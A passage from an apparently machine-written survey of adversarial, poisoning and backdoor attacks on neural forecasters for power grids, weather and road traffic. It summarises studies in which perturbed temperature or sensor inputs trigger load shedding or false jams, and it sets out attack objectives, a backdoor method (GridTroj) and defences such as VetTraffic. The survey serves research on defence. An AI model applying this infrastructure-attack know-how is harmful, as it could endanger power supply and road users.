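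$$\min_{u,\,p}\; C(p) + S(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{g} p_g^t = \hat{L}_t \;\text{ for every hour } t$$

Here $u$ records which plants are on, $p_g^t$ is the output of plant $g$ in hour $t$, $C$ is the cost of running the plants, $S$ is the cost of starting and stopping them, and $\hat{L}_t$ is the forecast demand. Other constraints keep each plant within its minimum and maximum output, limit how fast it can change its output (its ramp rate), and keep it on or off for a minimum time after each switch.

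The next day, economic dispatch divides the actual demand $L_t$ among the plants that are already on, a set called $G_t$:

$$\min_{p_t}\; C(p_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{g \in G_t} p_g^t = L_t$$

The day-ahead forecast affects this second problem only through $G_t$. A forecast error can leave $G_t$ with too few plants, too many, or plants that ramp too slowly. A reserve covers ordinary errors. In Chen, Tan and Zhang's simulations, the reserve is 3% of forecast demand, so an attack that lowers the forecast also shrinks the reserve meant to cover the resulting shortfall.

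Forecasts of wind and solar output inform the same decisions. *R2Energy* (Sheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) matches forecasts of up to an hour with real-time dispatch, forecasts of up to a day with reserves and day-ahead markets, and longer forecasts with unit commitment and maintenance. The chance of catching an error varies with the forecast horizon.

| Decision | What could expose a false forecast | What the operator can still do |
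|---|---|---|
| Choosing plants, a day or more ahead | A second forecast with its own data, or a person who compares the forecast with similar days | Change almost everything |
| Setting the reserve | Disagreement between several forecasts | Buy more reserve |
| Updating the plan during the day | Measured demand in the first hours | Start the faster plants |
| Real-time dispatch | The imbalance itself | Adjust running plants, use the reserve, cut off customers |
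| Bidding by batteries and virtual power plants | A trader's own limits on price and volume | Very little once the market has closed |

A second forecast helps only if it uses different input data. If both models get their temperatures from the same weather service, false temperature data will cause the same error in both forecasts, and their agreement will wrongly reassure the operator.

Grid operators can check past demand more easily than a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. Customers' use plus line losses must equal generation plus net imports, so an operator can compare the demand record with the generators' own meters. Chen, Tan and Zhang attacked the weather input, which is an obvious weak point because the temperature forecast has no such check.

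### The first attack followed through to operations

Chen, Tan and Zhang describe their study as the first to evaluate the security of load forecasting in power system operations. They trained a feed-forward network, a recurrent network and an LSTM on hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017. None of the three forecasters is a transformer. The inputs were past demand, temperature forecasts for Swiss cities, and indicators for the weather, hour, weekday and season.

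The attacker could change only the temperatures, by a few degrees at most, and didn't know the forecaster's weights or anything about the power plants. One black-box attack was transferred from a substitute model, and the other estimated the gradient by querying the real forecaster. The table shows the average percentage error when temperatures were changed by up to 4°F (about 2.2°C).

| Forecaster | Clean data | Substitute model | Queries |
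|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The substitute attack had favorable conditions, because the substitute was the same type of network as the target and was trained on the same data. The query attack did more damage without needing that data, and on the recurrent network it did almost as much damage as the white-box attack.

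Changing the temperature inputs by only 1°F moved some hourly forecasts by more than 500 MW, in a system whose demand runs between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. A real change of 1°F would hardly move demand by 5% or more, so most of the shift comes from a defect in the model. With changes of 5°F, the error passed 1,200 MW in some hours. The altered temperature curves still looked much like the originals.

The researchers then passed the forecasts to a simplified power system with seven generators, a total capacity of 11,900 MW and no limits on transmission lines. In the first test, covering three randomly chosen weeks, the attacker raised the forecasts. Small changes added little cost, mostly from starting unneeded plants. Larger changes sometimes produced a completely different schedule, and on some days the extra cost reached four to five times the normal hourly cost of about \$72,000. If that was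 the extra cost for the whole day, it was roughly \$290,000 to \$360,000, or about a fifth of a normal day's cost.

In the second test, which covered ten weeks, the attacker changed temperatures by up to 4°F to lower the forecasts, at times by more than 1,000 MW. The substitute attack led to load shedding (cutting off customers) on 19 of the 70 days (27%), and the query attack did so on 22 (31%). The schedules broke ramp limits more often, on 90% of days under the substitute attack and 86% under the query attack.

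In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator off, and midday demand exceeded the capacity of all the running plants, including reserve. On another day, the forecast understated how steeply demand would rise in the early morning. There was enough capacity for the day as a whole, but the running plants couldn't raise their output quickly enough.

The damage was so much greater than that of ordinary forecast errors because the shortfall exceeded the reserve. At a demand of 9,500 MW, a 3% reserve is 285 MW. That covers a typical error of 1.6%, or about 150 MW, but a shortfall of 1,000 MW is more than three times the reserve.

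These figures probably overstate the effect on a real grid. The simulated operator doesn't update the forecast during the day, start extra plants or import power, and real operators can usually do all three. The results table also has no row for clean forecasts, so it is hard to say how many of the ramp violations the attack caused. Violations occurred on nine days out of ten, which suggests that the simulated plants may have had trouble with steep rises even without the attack. The load shedding is easier to attribute to the attack, given the size of the shortfalls.

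The attacker was fairly unsophisticated. It shifted every hourly value in the same direction without knowing which hours mattered, so a better-informed attacker could probably do more damage with changes of the same size.

### Restarting a grid after a blackout

A local network restarting after a blackout may have only a few batteries and generators to absorb a forecast error, while a large interconnected grid can draw on many plants and neighbouring grids. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, examined how attacks on load forecasts affect the plan for reconnecting customers in stages.

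The attack also alters weather inputs. At each step it ranks the weather entries by gradient and changes only the few most influential ones. A second version estimates the gradient through queries. The planner then uses the false forecast to decide which customers to reconnect and when, giving priority to the most important loads. A detailed model of the network tests that plan against the true demand.

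Demand just after an outage is higher than normal, because heaters, fridges and air conditioners that would usually take turns all start together. Chao and colleagues model this as

$$P(t) = P_0\,\big(1 + a\,e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}\big)$$

where $P_0$ is normal demand, $t_0$ is the moment of reconnection, $a$ is the size of the surge and $\tau$ sets how quickly it fades. The surge multiplies any error in $P_0$. If $a$ is 0.8 and the forecast puts a neighbourhood's normal demand 1 MW too low, the plan is 1.8 MW short at the moment of reconnection.

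On a standard test network with 123 connection points, sparse changes to the weather data made some stages of the restoration impossible. In some cases the available sources couldn't supply the demand, and in others they couldn't ramp fast enough. An attacker would rarely have the opportunity, because the attack has to happen during or shortly before an outage. But the operator is also busy then, and the usual demand patterns don't help much in judging whether a forecast looks right.

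### Poisoned training data and the missing test on transformers

The work that comes closest to repeating the Swiss experiment with a transformer uses poisoning, which alters the training data instead of the live input. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, review such attacks on power grids and find them much less studied than attacks on live inputs, because researchers usually assume that training is secure. In one experiment they describe, load forecasting was vulnerable to altered demand records, altered temperature records or both, even with detectors in place. Another experiment poisoned an LSTM that several participants trained together without sharing their raw data. Joint training dilutes each participant's influence but gives an attacker more points of entry.

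The assumption that training is secure is weaker for a grid than for many other uses. Demand patterns change, so operators have to retrain their models often, using recent live readings as training data. If nobody removes the readings that an attacker altered to distort one forecast, they can also corrupt the next model.

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned PatchTST with a backdoor. The model forecasts normally until a trigger pattern appears in its input window, then produces a forecast the attacker chose in advance. Their method, GridTroj, selects that forecast by its effect on the grid. It scales one stretch of the forecast at a time, by up to 30%, and reruns the operator's optimisation to find the stretch that affects the grid most. It then searches past data for real profiles that would be costly if the operator planned for them by mistake, and adjusts them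 within physical limits.

The poisoned model was tested on three tasks in local distribution networks. The table shows how much worse the operator's result was than the best possible one, averaged over four test networks. BackTime is an earlier backdoor attack that uses a simple target shape and does not account for the effect on operations.

| Task | Clean PatchTST | BackTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
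| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 87.3% |
| Economic dispatch with a battery | 1.3% | 13.3% | 18.5% |
| Both, with electric-car charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 27.8% |

In one example, the triggered forecast overestimated solar power, so the operator didn't charge its batteries enough. It then had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt car charging in the evening. When the researchers assumed that the operator couldn't interrupt charging, the optimiser found no workable schedule. Two anomaly detectors were barely better than guessing at spotting the poisoned data.

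Chen, Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the forecaster's design, but their method trains the forecaster and the trigger together, which gives the attacker more control than they describe. The results therefore apply better to a supplier who delivers a compromised model than to an outsider who inserts false records into a database. Such a supplier is still a realistic concern for a utility that downloads a pretrained model, since the utility has to trust training it did not see.

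The study also includes an attack on live inputs for comparison, but that attack targets an LSTM. There still seems to be no published study that attacks a transformer's live inputs and traces the effect through a grid's day-ahead schedule or a market bid. Without one, nobody can say how often such an attack would exhaust a reserve or what it would cost.

The error figures for transformers on electricity datasets can't fill this gap, because averages hide the few hours in which a shortage would occur. Most also come from attacks on past load readings, and a model that also reads a weather forecast may respond quite differently to changes in the forecast than to changes in the load readings. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) is a good starting point. It compares Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, PatchTST and five other models on day-ahead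 load forecasting with uncertain weather inputs. A researcher could replace the ordinary weather errors with deliberately chosen ones and pass the resulting load forecasts to a scheduling model like the Swiss one.

### Bids by batteries and virtual power plants

A battery earns money by buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, so its operator needs a forecast of prices. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* uses a simple trading rule. For each day, the rule picks the pair of hours with the largest value of

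$$0.9\,\hat{P}_{\text{sell}} - \frac{\hat{P}_{\text{buy}}}{0.9}$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the forecast price and the factors of 0.9 account for energy lost in charging and discharging. The battery trades only if the result exceeds a threshold, here €50, which also stands for the wear from one cycle.

Suppose the true prices are €50 and €110. The formula gives €43.40, which is less than the €50 cost of wear, so the battery should stay idle. If an attacker lowers the first forecast to €46 and raises the second to €113, the formula gives €50.60 and the battery trades, losing about €7 per megawatt-hour at the true prices. Changes of 8% and 3% are enough because the correct result was already close to €50.

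The orders in this rule accept whatever price the market sets. A price limit would have protected the battery's operator, because the market would not have filled an order at a price worse than the limit. This helps only if the operator sets the limit without relying on the same false forecast.

A virtual power plant combines many small batteries, solar panels and flexible loads, and trades their output as if they were one plant. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, household meters send data to local control centres, which forecast demand, and the virtual power plant uses those forecasts for its bids and dispatch. The paper lists wrong market orders as one possible consequence of an attack, although its main results concern detection and repair. A false forecast for one home matters little, but if the same model serves thousands of homes and errs in the same direction for all of them, the errors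 add up instead of cancelling out.

Greater flexibility can also increase the damage. In Kortmann and Cramer's factory simulations, a plant with 50% spare capacity cut its power costs by up to 8.3% by shifting production to cheap hours, while one with 5% saved 3.2%. The more flexible plant followed the forecast more closely, so it did worse than the other under the strongest mirror attacks. However, it was still cheaper to run when the changes were small enough that a person might overlook them.

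### Wind, solar and the weather models behind them

Wind and solar forecasts respond to weather inputs in different ways. Sheng and colleagues use a simple physical formula for solar output as a share of capacity:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{R}{1000}\,\big[1 - 0.0035\,(T - 25)\big]$$

where $R$ is sunlight in watts per square metre and $T$ is air temperature in degrees Celsius. A 10% error in sunlight gives a 10% error in output. The 4°F change that caused so much trouble for the Swiss demand forecasters would change solar output by less than 1%.

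Wind power forecasts are more sensitive to small input changes. The turbine in the study starts at about 3 metres per second, reaches full power at about 12.5 and shuts down at 25. Between the first two speeds, output grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a forecast of 8.8 metres per second instead of 8 raises expected output by about a third. Near the shutdown speed, a small change in forecast wind speed can switch the power forecast from full output to zero. A neural network trained on data from real turbines will learn some version of both effects.

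Kortmann and Cramer summarise several earlier attacks on renewable forecasts. One study found wind forecasters especially vulnerable at high wind speeds, which fits the shape of the power curve. Another fed altered wind and solar forecasts into a power-flow model and found high costs and possible instability. Kortmann and Cramer's own attack on a price forecaster changed its solar and onshore wind inputs the most. When they removed impossible values, such as solar output at night, they eliminated a large part of the untargeted attack in some cases.

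An attacker could also target the upstream model that forecasts the weather. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib et al., 2025) describes a targeted attack on AI weather models. The attacker chooses a region and a false forecast for it, and the method searches for input changes that produce this forecast while leaving the forecasts for other regions nearly unchanged. The altered weather map must also look natural, so the method tries to preserve the relationships between neighbouring places and between successive days.

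FABLE uses a wavelet transform to split the weather map into smooth patterns and fine detail. For two successive values $a$ and $b$, the smooth part is $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and the detail is $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, and FABLE applies the same split across latitude and longitude. It then allows larger changes in the fine detail than in the smooth patterns, so the overall map stays recognisable. Deng and colleagues report that FABLE reaches its targets about as well as earlier attacks, with inputs that stay closer to the originals.

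Their tests include daily rainfall and temperature at 1,320 grid points across North America. Temperature is the input that Chen, Tan and Zhang altered, so an attack of this kind could in principle affect every load forecaster that uses the same weather model. That includes the second forecast meant to catch errors in the first.

Deng and colleagues also describe an attack by Imgrund and colleagues on diffusion-based weather models. These models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, build a forecast by gradually removing noise. By changing the input for specific regions, the attack can make the model predict extreme events that aren't coming. A false storm forecast could lead a grid operator to plan for wind farms shutting down, or to needlessly postpone maintenance and buy reserve.

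FABLE assumes full knowledge of the weather model, which is reasonable because the developers of GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora and several other models have published the weights. Changing the model's input would be harder for an attacker. FABLE alters the finished weather map, but forecasting centres build that map from many observations and a physical model, and this process can reject or dilute false readings. Nobody seems to have traced an attack from a weather model's input to a power plant schedule.

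### Storms and heatwaves

Extreme weather causes large forecast errors even without an attacker, so an attack looks unusual only if it causes larger ones. Sheng and colleagues tested 16 forecasting methods on 10.7 million hourly records from 902 wind and solar stations in China. The table shows average errors for day-ahead wind forecasts in Anhui province, as a percentage of capacity.

| Method | Normal weather | Heatwave | Rainstorm |
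|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, a recurrent network | 10.7 | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| DLinear | 12.0 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| iTransformer | 12.3 | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| Informer, an older transformer | 13.1 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| Autoformer, an older transformer | 21.5 | 16.5 | 48.6 |
| Turbine power curve only | 20.2 | 16.4 | 27.2 |

In a rainstorm, the GRU's error rises by about half. For 1,000 MW of wind power, the error goes from 107 to 160 MW, so an attack that added another 50 MW of error during a storm would be hard to tell from the effect of the weather. Rainstorms make up only about 0.4% of the Anhui wind records, so they barely affect the yearly average error.

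Sheng and colleagues conclude that simple recurrent networks are more reliable in extreme weather than complex transformers. The wind results support this for Autoformer, whose errors also varied greatly between training runs, but not for iTransformer, which did as well as the GRU in rainstorms. The age and design of a transformer seem to matter more here than the use of attention.

Errors in practice would be larger than these. The study gave every model a reconstruction of the actual weather instead of a forecast, to isolate the errors of the power forecast. An operator would also face errors in the weather forecast, which tend to be largest in fast-moving storms.

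Renewable output is easier to forecast during heatwaves because the skies are usually clear and the air is calm. The GRU's error for solar power in Anhui fell from 8.7% of capacity in normal weather to 6.8% in heatwaves. But calm air also reduces wind power. At the wind stations in Shanxi province, median output was 10% of capacity in heatwaves, compared with 16% in normal weather. Demand for cooling is also high, so the grid may have less spare capacity to absorb the error caused by an attack, even though forecasts are more accurate without one.

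### Attacks outside simulations

All the attacks on forecasts in these studies were simulated. The real incidents that *Detect, Repair and Audit* cites targeted control equipment instead of forecasts. In 2016, malware called Industroyer caused a blackout by sending commands to grid equipment, and US agencies have since warned that state-sponsored groups are exploiting industrial controllers at energy and water facilities. Attackers with that kind of access can cut the power without falsifying a forecast.

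An attack through a forecast would suit someone who can reach only external data, such as weather data, or who wants to profit from the market without being noticed. It would also be harder to recognise afterwards than malware, which leaves traces on the equipment it controls. Operators expect forecasts to be wrong, so investigators would also have to show that the input data were false. Public incident reports are therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has tried such an attack.

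## Road traffic control and routing

Traffic forecasts usually cover the next hour, and most of the people who act on them are drivers. A road authority can change signals and signs, but it can't assign each car a route the way a grid operator schedules power plants. A false forecast therefore does damage when thousands of drivers separately act on it, and the damage is often on roads whose sensors are working properly.

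### How forecasts reach the road

Navigation services use forecast speeds to estimate travel times and suggest the fastest route. Because travel time is distance divided by speed, the same speed error changes travel time more when traffic is slow. Lowering a forecast from 70 to 60 mph adds about 9 seconds per mile, but lowering it from 30 to 20 mph adds a full minute. Signal controllers can use traffic flow forecasts to decide how long each approach gets a green light. Traffic managers can use them to limit entry to a freeway, post warnings or send out crews before a queue forms.

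A sensor's own history doesn't reveal a jam that is about to reach it. Queues grow backwards from the point where traffic slows, so a low reading a mile ahead is often the best warning. Most traffic forecasters therefore link the sensors in a graph. Lin, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting*, set the strength of the link between sensors $i$ and $j$ as

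$$A_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance by road and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the link weakens. They remove any link below a cutoff. With $\sigma$ at 2 miles and a cutoff of 0.1, a sensor 1 mile away gets a weight of 0.78, one 2 miles away gets 0.37, and one 4 miles away gets no link. Distance by road works better than straight-line distance because two sensors can stand close together on roads that don't connect.

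A graph convolution averages the signals of linked sensors, and each added layer carries information one link further. Attention compares every sensor with every other, so the forecast for one train station can use data from a distant station with a similar daily pattern. Lin and colleagues' model uses both. Its mean absolute error (MAE) on a California dataset was 8.35, rising to 8.79 without the local graph layers and to 9.02 without attention. These connections between sensors also let one false reading affect the forecasts for other sensors.

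### The first attacks and an apparent cure

Liu, Liu and Jiang (*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, 2022) attacked Graph WaveNet, a convolutional graph model, by altering the readings of 10% of 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their attacker knew the model but not the future speeds, and used the gradient to pick the most influential sensors at each moment. The average error across the network rose from 1.98 to 6.13 mph.

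The reported degradation of up to 67.8% is the increase in error as a share of the attacked error: (6.13 − 1.98)/6.13 = 0.68. Measured against the clean error, the increase is 211%, so the error roughly tripled. On Los Angeles data, the strongest version of the attack raised the error by only 25%, from 6.35 to 7.94 mph.

The attacker could change each speed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that scale runs from 0 to 80 mph, the limit is 40 mph, enough to make a clear freeway look jammed. With such a loose limit, the choice of sensors hardly mattered, and picking them at random still raised the error to 5.90 mph.

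Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training made a model more robust when they attacked 10% of its sensors at each step than when they attacked 80%, which caused overfitting. They trained a second network to choose which sensors to attack. On the Bay Area data, with 20% of the sensors attacked (twice the share used in training), their method cut the error from 6.42 to 2.02 mph. The error without an attack barely changed, from 1.78 to 1.80 mph.

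These results suggest that an authority could protect its forecaster with almost no downside. But in both studies the attacker had access to sensors across the network, had to keep each change within a set limit, and aimed to raise the network's average error, a goal that real attackers seem unlikely to have.

### A more realistic attacker

Qingzhao Zhang, whose July 2026 study rejects the usual cap on changes, describes a realistic attacker in five parts:

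1. The attacker doesn't know the operator's model, and has to work with a substitute trained on public data or with a limited number of queries.
2. The attacker controls only a few sensors, because each one requires separate access.
3. The attacker sees only some of the network's readings and has to estimate the rest. One way is to find the smoothest pattern of speeds across the graph that agrees with the known readings.
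4. The attacker has a local goal, such as making one route look slow so that drivers avoid it.
5. A sensor under the attacker's control can report any value in its normal range, but the false readings have to fit with each other and change gradually, or they will stand out.

When an attack targets only a few sensors, a tester should measure the error at those sensors, because the network average understates the damage. Zhang targets five connected sensors and computes the mean absolute error over those five alone. In one test, this error rose from about 2 to 40 mph. If the forecasts for the other 320 sensors stayed the same, the network average would rise by only 38 × 5/325 ≈ 0.6 mph.

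Zhang's main tests give the attacker more power than this description implies. The attacker has full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) and can alter the sensors directly linked to the five targets, so it controls more than five sensors in total. In separate transfer tests, the attacker had only a substitute model. Attacks built on each substitute still raised the error at the target, but by less than the white-box attack.

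Keeping the model secret also does little to stop an attacker from choosing effective sensors to target. In three of four comparisons, attacking the sensors with the most links on the public road map did more damage than attacking sensors chosen using the gradient.

### Attacks shaped like congestion

Penalties for unnatural readings take the place of a cap in Zhang's attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ to the readings $X$ that minimises

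$$\sum_{i \in S_t} \ell\big(f(X+\delta)_i,\, y^{\text{jam}}\big) + \lambda_1\|\delta\|_1 + \lambda_2 R_{\text{sp}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{tm}}$$

The first term pulls the forecasts for the target sensors $S_t$ towards a low speed $y^{\text{jam}}$. The second penalises the total size of the changes. $R_{\text{sp}}$ sums the gaps between each reading and the average of its neighbours, and $R_{\text{tm}}$ sums $|z_t - 2z_{t-1} + z_{t-2}|$ over each sensor's readings $z$. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each penalty counts.

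Successive readings of 68, 63 and 58 mph add nothing to $R_{\text{tm}}$ because the speed falls by the same amount each time, while readings of 68, 58 and 68 mph add 20. The way to lower the forecast with the smallest penalty is therefore a gradual slowdown spread over neighbouring sensors, which also resembles the start of a real traffic jam.

Zhang tested five models, two of which use attention. One of them, STTN, is a spatial-temporal transformer that applies attention across sensors and over time. It reads an hour of data in 5-minute steps and predicts the next hour. The table shows STTN's average error at the five target sensors. The PEMS-BAY and METR-LA datasets contain speeds from the Bay Area and Los Angeles, respectively, and the PeMS-D4 dataset contains vehicle counts from the Bay Area.

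| STTN | PEMS-BAY (mph) | METR-LA (mph) | PeMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2.1 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Capped attack, no defence | 5.5 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| Congestion-shaped attack, no defence | 40.2 | 29.3 | 36.9 |
| Same attack, model trained on capped attacks | 20.4 | 30.7 | 13.6 |
| Same attack, model trained on congestion-shaped attacks | 7.1 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

Adversarial training on capped attacks cut STTN's error under congestion-shaped attacks by 49% on PEMS-BAY and 63% on PeMS-D4, so Zhang's description of it as "nearly useless" against such attacks is too strong for this model. On PeMS-D4 it worked better than training on congestion-shaped attacks. But an error of 20 mph is still far too large for choosing a route, and on METR-LA the training slightly increased the error.

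The description fits the other models better. Of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, only those two STTN results improved by more than 30%, and five got worse. Attention doesn't explain STTN's larger gains, because the other attention model, STAGGCN, gained at most 7%. An operator therefore can't assume that a result for one traffic model holds for another, or even for the same model on a different road network.

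Without a defence, STAGGCN's average error at the Los Angeles target was 105 mph, far above the speed of traffic there. Many of its forecasts must therefore have been negative or impossibly high, and a simple check on the output would have rejected them. STTN's errors are more worrying because a false forecast of 20 or 30 mph would pass such a check.

### A detector that feeds the forecaster

Zhang's own defence, VetTraffic, adds a detector in front of the forecaster. The detector compares each reading with those of the sensors upstream and downstream, and measures how the reading changes over time. A graph network turns the results into a suspicion score between 0 and 1. For example, a sensor that reports 45 mph while its neighbours on both sides report 68 mph would probably get a high score.

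Replacing every suspicious reading with its neighbours' average would be simpler, but it would discard correct readings along with false ones. It would also fail when the neighbours are false too. VetTraffic instead adds a learned correction to the input:

$$X_{\text{aug}} = X + g(X,\, s,\, PX,\, r_{\text{out}},\, r_{\text{in}})$$

Here $s$ is the suspicion score, $PX$ is the average of the neighbours, and $r_{\text{out}}$ and $r_{\text{in}}$ are the gaps between the reading and the values expected from traffic downstream and upstream. The correction $g$ starts at zero, so at first the forecaster receives its normal input. Zhang then trains the detector and the correction on clean and attacked data. The forecaster has already been trained on congestion-shaped attacks and stays fixed.

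VetTraffic's target error was 1 to 25% lower than that of that training alone in 13 of the 15 combinations. For STTN, the error fell from 7.1 to 5.6 mph on PEMS-BAY and from 17.5 to 17.2 vehicles on PeMS-D4. One of the remaining two combinations was a tie. The other was STTN on METR-LA, where the error rose from 20.9 to 21.8 mph because the attacker could exploit the added component. Zhang notes that METR-LA is the noisiest of the three datasets, which makes false readings harder to tell from real ones.

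The figure of 13 doesn't account for training on capped attacks, which takes less compute. That training gave STTN its best result on PeMS-D4 (13.6), so VetTraffic beat both kinds of adversarial training in 12 of the 15 combinations. Zhang repeated the runs for only three combinations, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

VetTraffic also kept an advantage when the attack spread one link further than in training, but its errors grew sharply. STTN's error on PEMS-BAY rose from 5.6 to 15.6 mph with VetTraffic, and from 7.1 to 21.0 mph without it. Zhang concludes that the detector's advantage grows as attacks become less like those in training. Tests with an even wider attack support this for Graph WaveNet, but for STGCN, another convolutional model, the advantage shrank from 3.3 to 2.0 mph.

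An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to keep the suspicion score low. Doing so raised the error of Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY only from 11.9 to 13.6 mph, slightly below the 14.2 mph of the model without a detector. Longer searches did more damage, with the error rising from 5.1 mph after 10 steps to 23.8 mph after 80. Zhang reasonably reads the steady rise as a sign that the defence isn't just hiding the gradient. But the main tests stop at 40 steps, when the error was apparently still climbing, so they probably understate the worst case.

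False alarms could also do harm, since a detector that dismisses a real jam as an attack leaves drivers heading into it. VetTraffic raised no false alarms on the slowest quarter of the clean data and flagged 62 to 100% of the attacks. This is good evidence that it can handle an ordinary rush hour, but weaker evidence that it can handle a crash or sudden road closure, which is much rarer in the data and changes speeds abruptly. An operator should test the detector on recorded crashes before relying on it.

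### Five miles of freeway

Zhang describes one attack on speed forecasts for a Bay Area freeway, using Graph WaveNet rather than STTN. The true speed was 68.1 mph. The attacker lowered the readings from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion. The undefended model then forecast a jam at 31 mph. The table converts the speeds into travel times over five miles.

| Speed used for the estimate | Speed (mph) | Time for five miles | Increase |
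|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 68.1 | 4 min 24 s | – |
| Forecast, no defence | 31 | 9 min 41 s | 120% |
| Forecast after training on congestion-shaped attacks | 53.9 | 5 min 34 s | 26% |
| Forecast with VetTraffic | 60.3 | 4 min 59 s | 13% |
| The false readings themselves | 58.6 | 5 min 7 s | 16% |

Zhang reports that the attack increases travel time by 26%. This figure corresponds to the 53.9 mph forecast from the model already trained on this kind of attack. For the undefended model, the increase is 120%, so 26% greatly understates the attack's effect without a defence.

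Zhang considers a 26% increase enough to trigger rerouting. Over five miles, though, that adds only 70 seconds, so it would divert drivers only if another route was almost as fast. The undefended forecast adds more than five minutes, which would make many more alternatives look faster.

A navigation service that used the false readings without a forecaster would have overestimated the travel time by only 16%. The undefended and adversarially trained models both did worse because they predicted that the small slowdown would grow, and predicting such growth is usually the purpose of a traffic forecaster.

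### False data in signals and navigation

Research outside forecasting provides evidence that false traffic data can change what signals and maps do. The most detailed evidence comes from *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), in which Chen, Yin and colleagues simulated a single car sending false data to I-SIG, a signal control system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG uses the position and speed that cars broadcast to plan the next green lights, and it had cut total delay by 26.6% in tests at real intersections.

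I-SIG depends on a very short forecast, although it has no neural network. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) explains that the system estimates each car's arrival time by dividing its distance from the stop line by its speed. It then searches for the signal plan with the least total delay. For example, a car 200 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second should arrive in 20 seconds, and a false speed would change that estimate.

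In the 2018 simulations, one false car raised total delay by up to 68.1%. Without an attack, I-SIG cuts delay by 26.6%, so the attack made delay up to 23.4% higher than with the old signals (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

One car had so much influence because the roadside computer was too slow to plan far ahead. It planned only two stages of the signal cycle and prioritized serving as many cars as possible within them, so a single late arrival could distort the whole plan. When Chen, Yin and colleagues let the system plan five stages, and every car was broadcasting, the attack increased the delay by only 4.8%.

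The longer plan didn't help when only some cars were broadcasting. The system then had to estimate where the other cars were, and the false data made it count cars that didn't exist. Delay rose by 133 to 193%. Queues of real cars waiting to turn left spilled into the lanes beside them and blocked the road. In one simulation, 22% of the cars on the affected approach took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

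The best-known real incident is an art project by Simon Weckert. According to The Next Web, he had a cart with 99 phones wheeled through Berlin in the summer of 2019 and published the results the following February. ABC News' *Artist tricks Google Maps into recording traffic jam with 99 cellphones* (2020) describes a video in which a bridge changes from green to red on the map, indicating a jam, although the bridge was clear.

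The stunt shows that false data could reach a public traffic map, but not that it changed any driver's route or affected Google's forecasts. Those forecasts are still a plausible target. Liu, Liu and Jiang cite a 2021 paper on a graph neural network that predicts arrival times in Google Maps, and such a model needs recent traffic data as input.

Vehicles' reactions to false data can also produce accurate data that cause further harm. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, recorded a simulated car reacting to a false message. The car then broadcast its new movement correctly, and another car reacted to that broadcast. Something similar could happen on a larger scale when a false forecast diverts drivers. The congestion they cause on other roads is real, so a detector that looks for false readings would not be expected to flag it.

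### What limits the harm

How much a diversion costs depends on how busy the other roads are. A standard formula for the travel time on a road is

$$W(n) = f\left(1 + b\left(\frac{n}{c}\right)^{p}\right)$$

where $f$ is the time on an empty road, $n$ is the traffic and $c$ is the capacity. With the usual values of $b = 0.15$ and $p = 4$, take a road that needs 10 minutes when empty. Raising its traffic from 50 to 75% of capacity adds 23 seconds to the trip. Raising it from 125 to 150% adds almost four minutes. The same false forecast can therefore be a nuisance at night and cause serious delays in the rush hour.

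*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) uses this formula to simulate a contest between an attacker and a detector. The attacker can add any amount to the reported travel time of any road, and drivers tend to choose whichever route looks fastest. The detector monitors the reported times and can raise an alarm, which ends the attack, but it is penalized for each false alarm. Each side learns by trial and error to beat the other's best strategies so far.

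With the trained detector running, the strongest attack still raised total travel time by 24 to 38% on three road networks. The 38% increase occurred in a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 76 road segments. The simulated attacker was unusually powerful because it could see every car and alter the data for every road. But the detector had an advantage too, because one correct alarm blocked all further false data. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that a real operator could ignore crowdsourced data and switch to historical averages and trusted road sensors. The historical averages would be wrong if there had also been a crash that day.

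Real traffic can also reveal a false jam. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports that the Berlin trick worked only while the cart kept moving along an empty street. As soon as one vehicle drove past at normal speed, the map showed normal traffic again. This protection could weaken if drivers avoid the road because of the false jam, since fewer cars would then pass at normal speed and correct the map. A navigation service could keep sending a small share of drivers down the suspect road to check.

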